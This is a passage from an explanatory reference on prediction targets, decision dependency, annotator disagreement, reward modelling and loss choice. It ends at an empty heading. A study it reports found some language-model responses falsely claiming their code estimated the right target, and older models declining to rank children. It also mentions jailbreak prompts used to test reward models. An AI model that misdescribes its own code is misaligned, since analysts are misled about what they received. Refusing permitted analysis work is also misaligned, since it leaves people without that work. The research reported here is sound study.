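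If staff investigated a share p of a group, and the investigated children were otherwise like the rest, the recorded rate understates the untreated risk by p times the reduction in risk from investigation. For group A, that is 0.5 × 30, or 15 percentage points. If p and the benefit were the same for every group, all the rates would fall equally and the ranking would not change. The ranking can be wrong if staff helped some groups more often or more effectively than others, as a competent agency would try to do.

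The effect can be large in real records. Zhang and Coston cite estimates for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff investigated about half of the calls. The recorded re-referral rate was 25%, but it would have been an estimated 30% if staff had investigated none of the calls and 20% if they had investigated all of them.

### Training on untreated cases

The usual remedy, as mentioned earlier, is to train the model only on screened-out children. Stated exactly, this gives the right answer under three conditions:

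1. Consistency: a screened-out child's recorded outcome is that child's Y(0). (A related condition is that investigating one child does not affect another child's outcome.)
2. Conditional ignorability: among children with the same features X, the decision to investigate was unrelated to Y(0).
3. Overlap: for every combination of features that the model will meet, staff screened out at least some children.

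The derivation is short:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from conditional ignorability, which makes the screened-out children representative of everyone with the same features. The second follows from consistency, which makes their recorded outcomes the same as their untreated outcomes. Overlap ensures there are records to average. In a group A of 100 children, 50 had no investigation and 20 of those 50 had another report, which gives the correct 40%.

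Another method weights each uninvestigated child by 1 divided by the probability of not being investigated. That probability is one half here, so each of the 20 reports counts twice, which gives 40 out of 100, or 40% again.

Conditional ignorability is the condition most likely to fail, because staff often know things that are not in the records. Suppose that half the children in group A have an untreated risk of 60% and the other half 20%. Staff can tell which half a child is in from what callers say, but nobody records this information. If staff investigate the high-risk half, the remaining children have a rate of 20%, so the remedy gives 20% when the true average is 40%. The remedy can even make the estimate worse. If investigation lowers the high-risk half's rate only from 60% to 50%, training on all the records gives 35%, which is closer to the true average.

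A team cannot detect this problem from the data, because the relevant information is missing from every record. The team has to ask the staff how they made their decisions.

Even a perfect estimate of E[Y(0) | X] does not determine which children the agency should investigate first. Suppose group C has a 50% risk without an investigation and a 45% risk with one. Ranking by untreated risk puts C ahead of A. But every 100 investigations would prevent 30 further reports in group A and only five in group C, so ranking by benefit puts A first. The choice depends on whether one thinks the agency should prevent as many further reports as it can or that it owes most to the children in greatest danger. The health systems in Obermeyer's study avoided this question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would also benefit most.

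### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case of decision dependency comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. As *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts, one method the project tried produced readable rules, and one of these rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

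The pattern was real, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that was keeping them alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. It knew several ways to repair that error, but feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a visible weight. On one dataset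 its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct that weight by hand.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model again assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same explanation for these patterns, but would want to investigate before changing the model.

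Training on untreated cases would not have worked well. Hospitals admitted most of the asthmatic patients, so there may have been too few at home to learn from (a failure of overlap). Removing asthma from the model would treat asthmatic patients as having average risk, when their risk is higher. Setting the weight by hand relies on a doctor's estimate of that risk.

The correct estimate also depends on why asthmatic patients did better. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract about the same project, reports that doctors thought people with asthma might also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If so, part of their advantage does not come from the hospital's decision, and a doctor deciding whether to admit them would want the model's estimate to include that part.

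### When designers and decision-makers mean different things

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the pneumonia case to describe a broader problem called target specification bias. It arises when a tool's designers turn the target into something they can record, but in a way that does not match how decision-makers define it. The designers' target was whether patients died, while the doctors wanted to know how likely patients were to die if they all received the same care. This mismatch would remain even if the records of deaths were perfectly accurate.

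Tal distinguishes target specification bias from more familiar errors, such as a clerk entering a result wrongly or a test missing a disease, which make the label inaccurate. Target specification bias can occur even when the label is accurate, because the decision-maker is asking about something that did not happen. It also differs from using cost in place of need, where the label and the target are different kinds of thing and a better label can help. Death is already the right kind of outcome for the pneumonia model, but no hospital has records of which patients would have died if everyone had received the same care.

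Collecting more records of the same kind therefore does not help. In a later summary, Tal adds that the bias tends to become more pronounced as data quality improves, because the lower death rate among asthmatic patients was real and is clearer in cleaner data.

Decision dependency is probably the most common source of target specification bias, but not the only one. Tal gives the example of a model that learns to detect skin cancer from biopsy results. Black patients in the US typically receive a diagnosis at a later stage, so the records may contain too few of their early cancers. A doctor wants to know what diagnosis a patient would receive if the process worked equally well for everyone. Training only on untreated patients would not fix this, because the problem is who received a timely test.

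"The same care for everyone" is also too vague to define a target. Asthmatic patients might do as well as others if every pneumonia patient went to intensive care, but they would do much worse if every patient went home, and a doctor deciding whom to admit needs that comparison. Tal accepts that several such scenarios may be relevant and that choosing among them takes medical judgement. He also notes that patients, doctors, managers and insurers may specify the same target differently.

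Tal argues that correcting this bias can improve accuracy and fairness together. Moving asthmatic patients up the list makes the pneumonia model less accurate about recorded deaths but more accurate about what doctors want to know. That seems right for asthma, where everyone involved would want the correction. But people who disagree about fairness may define the target to fit their own views, and each side could then call its own model the accurate one.

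### Whether language models choose the right target

The experiment by Zhang and Coston described earlier also concerned decision dependency. They tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, collecting 9,240 responses in three settings: child-welfare screening, enrolment in a healthcare programme and enrolment in job training. The prompts ranged from a bare request with a description of the data to full instructions.

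One of the intermediate prompts described the setting in plain language without naming the target or a method. The table shows how often the code used an appropriate procedure to estimate what the outcome would be without intervention.

| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Older models, plain description | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, plain description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
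| Healthcare | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models clearly did better, and the results for plain descriptions are encouraging. But the description in the child-welfare prompt mentioned that outcomes might depend on the screening decision and that screening "may have protective effects". An analyst who writes that has already noticed most of the problem, so the prompts without guidance are a better test of whether a model will warn an analyst who hasn't noticed it.

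Models also varied widely around the child welfare average. Without guidance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used an appropriate procedure in 24 of 30 responses, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Models may have scored high in the employment setting partly because the dataset, which researchers who study cause and effect have used for decades, was in their training data.

Many responses described the problem in their text but did not address it in their code. Among the newer models without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. One response about job training explained that its predictive model estimated earnings under the historical mix of people who did and did not enroll, rather than earnings without training.

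Like many others, such a response is at least honest. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that noticed the problem without solving it, 63 warned that their code did not estimate risk without intervention. These models arguably followed the prompt, which requested a model of recorded re-referrals. But the prompt also said the predictions would inform future screening decisions, and recorded re-referrals are the wrong target for that. A warning also helps only if it is read, and the staff who later see a ranked list of children may never read it.

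False assurances are more dangerous, but they have become rare. When the prompts described the setting in plain language, whether or not they stated the target, 8.1% of the older models' responses contained a false claim that the code estimated the right target or an inaccurate description of the code. Only two of the newer models' 1,350 responses contained either.

Both groups of models were worse at stating assumptions. Among responses that trained on untreated cases when the prompt told them to, only 21% from the newer models and 2% from the older models named any of the conditions that make this valid. Where staff relied on unrecorded information, an analyst who followed a response that named none of them could get a worse estimate than before, with no warning.

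The study has some limits. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, and another language model did most of the scoring, although it agreed with a human scorer on 104 of 105 responses when judging the newer models' code. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. Fewer than 1% of the healthcare records involved someone enrolled in the programme, so ignoring enrolment would barely change most predictions, and the 2% success rate there may matter less than it seems. Older models also declined to rank individual children in 44 responses, which reflects an objection to the whole project and not just to its target.

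### When an imperfect target is good enough

A defender of recorded outcomes could reply that these criticisms would rule out any target, since every proxy is imperfect. Tal says that no recorded quantity exactly matches what people want to know, and that the same is true of physical measurement. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Scientists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal, for example by varying the density of the atoms and calculating how the clock would run at zero density. They can rely on an imperfect clock because they know a good deal about its errors.

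The same standard applies to prediction targets. A proxy is good enough if the team has evidence about how much it differs from what decision-makers want, and if the remaining error is unlikely to change decisions in a way that matters. High accuracy in predicting the proxy does not show that either condition is met.

A team can check the target against a second measure of the construct by comparing people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. The second measure will also have flaws. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients have less access to doctors, the true gap may be larger than the one between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions. Agreement among measures with different flaws is therefore more convincing than any one of them. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which do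 not depend on a diagnosis in the same way, also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

A team can also train models on several defensible targets and compare whom each would select. If the lists are nearly identical, the choice of target has little effect on who gets help. If one group's share nearly doubles from one target to another, as it did at the hospital, the team needs a reason beyond convenience for its choice.

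For decision dependency, the team needs to know how often people intervened in the past and how much difference it made. Sometimes the frequency alone is enough. If staff intervened in 2% of cases of every kind, and their choices didn't depend on anything missing from the records, then the recorded rate of a yes-or-no outcome can differ from the untreated rate by at most two percentage points. If they intervened in half of the cases, the team also needs evidence about the effect, ideally from a trial. Caruana and colleagues point out that varying patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical, so hospitals often have to rely on doctors who can explain the patterns in their records.

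The amount of evidence needed depends on what is at stake. Tal thinks matching the labels may be enough for recommending products to shoppers, but not for medical decisions. An asthmatic patient may die if a hospital misjudges her condition and sends her home, which is far worse than a shop losing a sale because it misjudged a customer's taste.

The manufacturer of the health software repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace cost as the target with an index that combined predicted costs and predicted health, leaving the rest of the software unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias, but it does not show whether the remaining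 excess is acceptable or how much weight the index should give to saving money.

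## Using people's judgements as labels and preferences

For many questions, such as whether a comment is hateful or which of two chatbot answers is better, no later event settles the answer, so teams ask people and train models on their judgements. People often disagree, and someone has to decide how to combine their judgements into one training signal.

### Majority votes

Suppose three of five annotators call a comment hateful and two do not. The usual procedure is to take a majority vote and record "hateful". A comment that all five called hateful gets the same label, and training pushes the model towards certainty about both comments.

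Majority voting works well if annotators share one standard and disagree only because they make mistakes. If each of five annotators is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. With 25 annotators, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic works against a minority. Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a community that uses a certain word as a friendly greeting, while everyone else reads it as an insult. If every panel of five includes one member of the community, the others outvote her 4 to 1 on every comment that contains the word. If panels are drawn at random, her community has a majority on about 6% of panels of five and on fewer than 0.1% of panels of 25. Larger panels therefore remove the minority's view from the labels along with random mistakes.

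Real annotators differ in this way. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic.

Some procedures give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. If reliability is measured by agreement with other annotators, people who consistently hold a minority view will look careless, and their judgements will count even less. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating the problem as one of social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences, instead of treating annotators only as error-prone sources of a single correct answer.

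### Training on the distribution of labels

A soft label keeps the split. For the comment with three votes against two, it is p = (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). If the model assigns the K possible labels probabilities q₁, …, q_K, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

L(p, q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K)

With the majority label, a model that gives the comment a 99% probability of being hateful has a loss of 0.01, and a model that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. With the soft label, the losses are 1.85 and 0.67. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty, whereas the loss with the soft label is lowest at a probability of 60%.

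Training on each vote separately has the same effect on average, because the mean of three losses of −log q₁ and two of −log q₂ is the soft-label loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared these methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. Majority labels gave an accuracy of 85.7% and soft labels 86.9%. Calibration differed more. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with soft labels. When the researchers kept only five votes per photograph, training on one randomly drawn vote at a time predicted people's labels slightly better than training on soft labels did, perhaps because five votes give only a rough estimate of what most people think.

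Soft labels don't remove the need for a decision. In the greeting example, a perfectly trained model would give "insult" a probability of 0.8, so a platform that removes comments above 0.5 would still remove every such greeting. But the platform could at least see the disagreement and send these comments to a moderator who knows the community. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that testing a model against soft labels measures how well it matches the spread of opinion, not whether it leads to good decisions.

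A soft label also omits who cast each vote, so a 4–1 split looks the same whether the dissenter misread the comment or belongs to a community that is outvoted every time.

### Collecting views or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that a team should decide before collecting labels whether it wants annotators' own views or consistent use of one standard. In descriptive annotation, the team asks annotators what they think and treats differences of opinion as data. In prescriptive annotation, the team gives them written guidelines and treats disagreement as a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them.

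To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They assigned 20 people at random to each of three sets of instructions:

- The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful.
- The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines.
- The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

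Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. The short definition given to the control group did not increase agreement. A team that supplies such a definition may think it is enforcing a standard when it is collecting opinions, and taking a majority vote then hides the mistake.

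High agreement shows that the labels are reliable, not that the guidelines are good. But people can read and dispute a written rule, which is much harder with the unstated reasons behind a majority vote.

Prescriptive annotation is the right choice for the benefits office, because its rules already set a severity standard. It is also right for social media companies that enforce a content policy, because the policy sets the standard. A researcher studying what the public regards as a severe disability needs descriptive annotation, because guidelines would replace the opinions she wants to measure.

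Both approaches take a lot of work to do well. A fair picture of opinion on each item requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the right population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but only 15 items. Guidelines take expertise to write, and their writers may ignore the people the guidelines affect. Guidelines also never cover every case, so annotators fill the gaps with their own views. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied. It proposes storing the guideline with the label, which would help reviewers find labels that aren't based on any guideline.

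### Whether disagreement goes away

If disagreement were only noise, collecting more judgements would reveal one answer per item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), using a standard language task in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second is true. About 50 people rated each pair of sentences on a sliding scale. For each of 496 pairs, the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ratings they had set aside.

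Most pairs had one consensus, but about 20% had a sizeable second cluster of ratings, which a single average would misrepresent. For one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a smaller experiment, such disagreements grew when people were given more context. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the extra spread, but tiredness is less likely to produce two separate clusters.

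A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new judgements for each of about 3,100 sentence pairs on which the original five annotators had split 3 to 2. The majority answer changed for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% from another.

Two of their examples show how little a 3–2 vote reveals. In one, three of five annotators had said that if a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that this might or might not be true. In the other, three of five had said that a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the new annotators split 50–50. The original dataset recorded the same definite answer for both pairs. A larger panel would have corrected the headphones label but found no majority for the parachute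 one.

Carelessness probably does not explain these splits. Nie and colleagues tested their annotators throughout on items with nearly unanimous answers, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right.

### What models learn from disagreement

Recent work has tried to predict disagreement as well as preserve it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams worked with up to four datasets, covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. The three best teams predicted individual annotators' labels first, then pooled those predictions to get the distribution.

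The size of the gain depended on the dataset. For paraphrases, where the same four people rated every item and explained their ratings, the best system's predictions were off by 8% of the scale on average, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common rating. For irony, where 506 annotators each labelled only some of the items, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether these systems can predict labels from new annotators.

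Other results are mixed too. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find enthymemes, which are arguments that leave something unstated. A model trained on majority labels found 61% of the implicit ones, and a model trained on soft labels found 71%. Annotators disagree most about these implicit cases, and majority voting tends to label them as having no enthymeme. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole difference.

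*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels and individual labels had more effect on which comments a model and annotators agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall. This is a reason to check who gains and who loses from a new method, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

### From choices to rewards

People find it hard to give a chatbot's answer a score out of 100, so developers often show them two answers and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. For some mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the answer instead.

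Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer a has a utility u(a), and that people choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

How often people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference in utility between the two. If the difference is 0, people choose each answer half the time. If it is 1, they choose the answer with the higher utility 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the utilities to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

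If raters choose a over b in 60% of comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The result is the same whether every rater picks a six times out of ten, or 60% of raters always pick a and 40% always pick b. In the first case, a is slightly better for everyone, but in the second it is clearly worse for 40% of raters. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases because it is trained without information about who made each choice.

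Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every option a voter ranks below it. They assume that raters compare all pairs equally often, that data is unlimited and that the reward model can assign any scores.

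Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them in the order B, C, A. An answer gets two points each time a rater puts it first and one point each time a rater puts it second.

| Answer | Points from the 60 raters | Points from the 40 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Although 60% of the raters prefer A to both of the others, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their choices gives B the highest utility, about 0.31 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time.

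B may still be the better choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. Majority rule and the Borda count reflect different ideas of what a group owes its members, and a developer who uses the standard loss adopts one of these ideas, perhaps without knowing it.

The Borda winner also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever selects the answers that raters see can therefore change which one the chatbot learns to give, even if nobody's opinion changes. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who prefer A ranked C above B, A would win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people with a political interest in a chatbot's answers might.

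Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that reading about the grant makes each of 80 richer students one unit worse off and each of 20 poorer students 20 units better off. Mentioning it then has a net benefit of 320 units, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

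Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank answers by their average benefit, so a better algorithm cannot fix this in general. A developer would have to ask people how much each answer matters to them, but people with extreme preferences would then have more influence.

### Keeping several standards

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one. In one version, each answer has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a beats b is

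Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utilities. In both, a wide spread suggests that raters applied conflicting standards.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. They were then tested on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it matched human raters' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary requests.

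| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, list of utilities | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranking by low utilities | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model became safer because each answer was ranked by the 1st percentile of its utility distribution, near the bottom of its range. Keeping the distribution was not enough on its own. Under this ranking, an answer that does badly by either standard gets a low rank, however well it does by the other. This gives the harshest standard a veto, which makes sense for instructions on building a weapon. But for a question about abortion, it would penalise any clear answer that some raters strongly dislike. The experiment tested only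 the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

Another approach, jury learning, makes the weighting explicit. Röttger and colleagues describe it as using a model to predict how a group of annotators with specified social characteristics would judge an item. In the greeting example, a developer could give the community half of the seats on the jury instead of a fifth. People can then see and dispute the number of seats, just as they can with the weight w in the transplant formula.

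Jury learning depends on accurately predicting what people think, and group membership may not predict that well. The winning team in the 2025 competition found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels improved its predictions a great deal, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team got better results using nationality and ethnicity, so the usefulness of demographic details may depend on the model and the task.

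### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model rate answers instead. A model judge can apply one written standard to millions of answers, but it is sensitive to things that should not matter, such as an answer's length or the order in which the answers appear.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that model judges gave the same text inconsistent scores in repeated runs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging all the ratings a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, works better than taking the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another answer a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and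 2.65.

These probabilities describe the model's uncertainty, not the range of opinion among people. *What Majority Labels Hide* also tested prompting language models to predict the annotators' vote count or to imitate individual annotators. Neither approach consistently matched the annotators better than asking for a single label.

Before relying on a model judge, developers usually check how often it agrees with human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can be misleading when an item has more than one defensible rating. If a rater thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable but has to pick one, she might pick "not toxic", while a model that would also accept either rating might pick "toxic". The check would count this as an error by the model.

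Forced choices also hide whether raters find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose "not toxic" and 40 choose "toxic". If the 60 all think "toxic" would be wrong, only 40 people find that rating reasonable. If the 60 think either rating is reasonable, all 100 do. A platform that hides any comment most people could reasonably call toxic should leave the comment up in the first case and hide it in the second, but the recorded votes are identical. The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that, when raters may find several options reasonable, forced choices cannot reveal how many people find each one reasonable.

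The remedy is to have raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared this method with the standard check on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by the standard check performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. The difference should be small for tasks where almost every item has only one reasonable rating.

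### Mistakes and single rules

Preserving every disagreement would be a mistake, because some disagreements come from annotators' errors. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences in which the reader must supply a missing action, such as "she began the book". Annotators disagreed a lot, mostly because they found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the obvious one. Usually only one label was correct, so soft labels would have taught a model to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

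Asking people for reasons can help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. They then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. If nobody, including the person who gave it, defends a label, it is probably a mistake. If others accept the explanation even though they chose a different label, the disagreement is probably genuine. The method is laborious, requiring 7,732 extra judgements for those 500 pairs.

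Some uses also need a single answer, even when the disagreement is reasonable. The benefits office can't pay someone 60% of a benefit because three of five reviewers thought she qualified. But a majority vote doesn't give the office a consistent rule. Suppose 60% of all reviewers think a borderline condition meets the standard. A random panel of five will approve an applicant with that condition 68% of the time, so the office will refuse about a third of these applicants because of who happened to read their files.

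To treat these applicants alike, the office needs a guideline on whether the condition qualifies. It should still keep the individual votes, because managers can use repeated 3–2 splits on one condition to find where the guidelines are unclear. They can then settle the question openly, and reviewers can relabel the affected files before anyone trains a model on them.

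## Choosing the loss, reward or scoring rule

Even when every label is right, a team has to decide how much each kind of mistake counts. Training searches for the predictions with the smallest average penalty, so changing the penalty can change which predictions are best.

### One set of records, three answers

Suppose the benefits office wants to tell each new applicant how long a decision will take. It has records of five earlier applicants with similar files. Four waited 10 days and one waited 160. The software has to give the next such applicant a single number, a.

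With squared error, (y − a)², the best number is the mean. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives Σ(yᵢ − a) = 0, so a = 200/5 = 40. With absolute error, |y − a|, the best number is the median, which is 10. Moving from 10 to 11 would add a day of error for each of the four short waits and remove only one day for the long wait. The last column of the table uses a loss that counts each day of underestimation nine times as heavily as a day of overestimation.

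| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Total when underestimates count ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 22,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| 40 days | 18,000 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 160 days | 90,000 | 600 | 600 |

Each loss corresponds to a different question. If the office pays a daily allowance to people who are waiting, it needs the mean for its budget, because five applicants at 40 days each make the true total of 200 days. For someone who wants to know what usually happens, 10 days is a better prediction. Someone who has to save enough rent money to last until the decision may want the 160-day figure.

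Engineers often choose absolute error because extreme values affect it less. That is a good technical reason if the 160 days is a typing mistake. But if a real applicant waited 160 days, the answer doesn't reflect how long his wait was, and would still be 10 days if he had waited 1,600.

### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

The five-to-one loss at the start of this reference, which led a clinic to call back patients with a 30% risk, is an instance of a general rule. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the result of the right decision. Calling her back has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of pM. Calling her back is better when (1 − p)F < pM, or

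p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the probability threshold for answering "yes" should be 0.5. Software that answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.5 therefore weights the two mistakes equally, whether or not anyone intended it to. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, discusses a bank that classifies loan applicants as low-risk or high-risk. The ratio between the cost of accepting an applicant who would default and the cost of refusing one who would repay depends on how the bank weighs taking financial risks against financial security. As an invented example, suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a customer repays and loses $9,000 when one defaults. It should then refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 0.1, including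 an applicant who is 85% likely to repay.

This calculation counts only the bank's money. Refusal might also cost a reliable applicant $2,000 because he can't buy the car he needs for work. If the bank included that loss, the threshold would be 3,000/12,000, or 0.25, and he would get the loan. Karaca bases the costs on how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate, but the applicant isn't one of the users.

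The measures teams use to compare finished models also contain penalties. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Another model finds nine of the ten cancers but raises 50 false alarms, so it is 94.9% accurate. The second model is better if a miss is worse than about six false alarms.

Karaca agrees that accuracy is misleading in such cases and prefers the F-1 score for rare conditions. Karaca also thinks that the reasons for preferring one measure to another are independent of social values. This is doubtful, because the F-1 score itself sets a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. The second model's F-1 score is 0.26, and finding the tenth cancer would raise it only if that caused no more than six extra false alarms, whereas a clinic might gladly accept a hundred. Karaca more plausibly claims that checking whether a model's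 predictions match the recorded labels involves no social values.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were already debating a version of this problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premises that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, and that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

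The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that it arises throughout research, because scientists can also be wrong about which methods are reliable, which data are sound and how to interpret them. One of the paper's examples is laboratory research on whether pollutants called dioxins cause cancer in animals. Researchers compare cancer rates in animals that received the chemical and animals that did not, and the significance level determines how big the difference must be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but misses more harmful ones, and reducing both errors at once requires a better experiment.

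Douglas observes that researchers usually take the significance level from their field's tradition or their statistical software, much as developers leave a threshold at 0.5. She argues that anyone who chose a level deliberately would have to consider the harm from each kind of error, though she doesn't claim that the conventions have worked badly.

Hempel and Douglas both think that values affect only how much evidence someone should require before acting, and are not themselves evidence. A company's wish that dioxin were safe is not evidence that it is safe. Similarly, F and M change the clinic's threshold without changing p.

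### Reporting only probabilities

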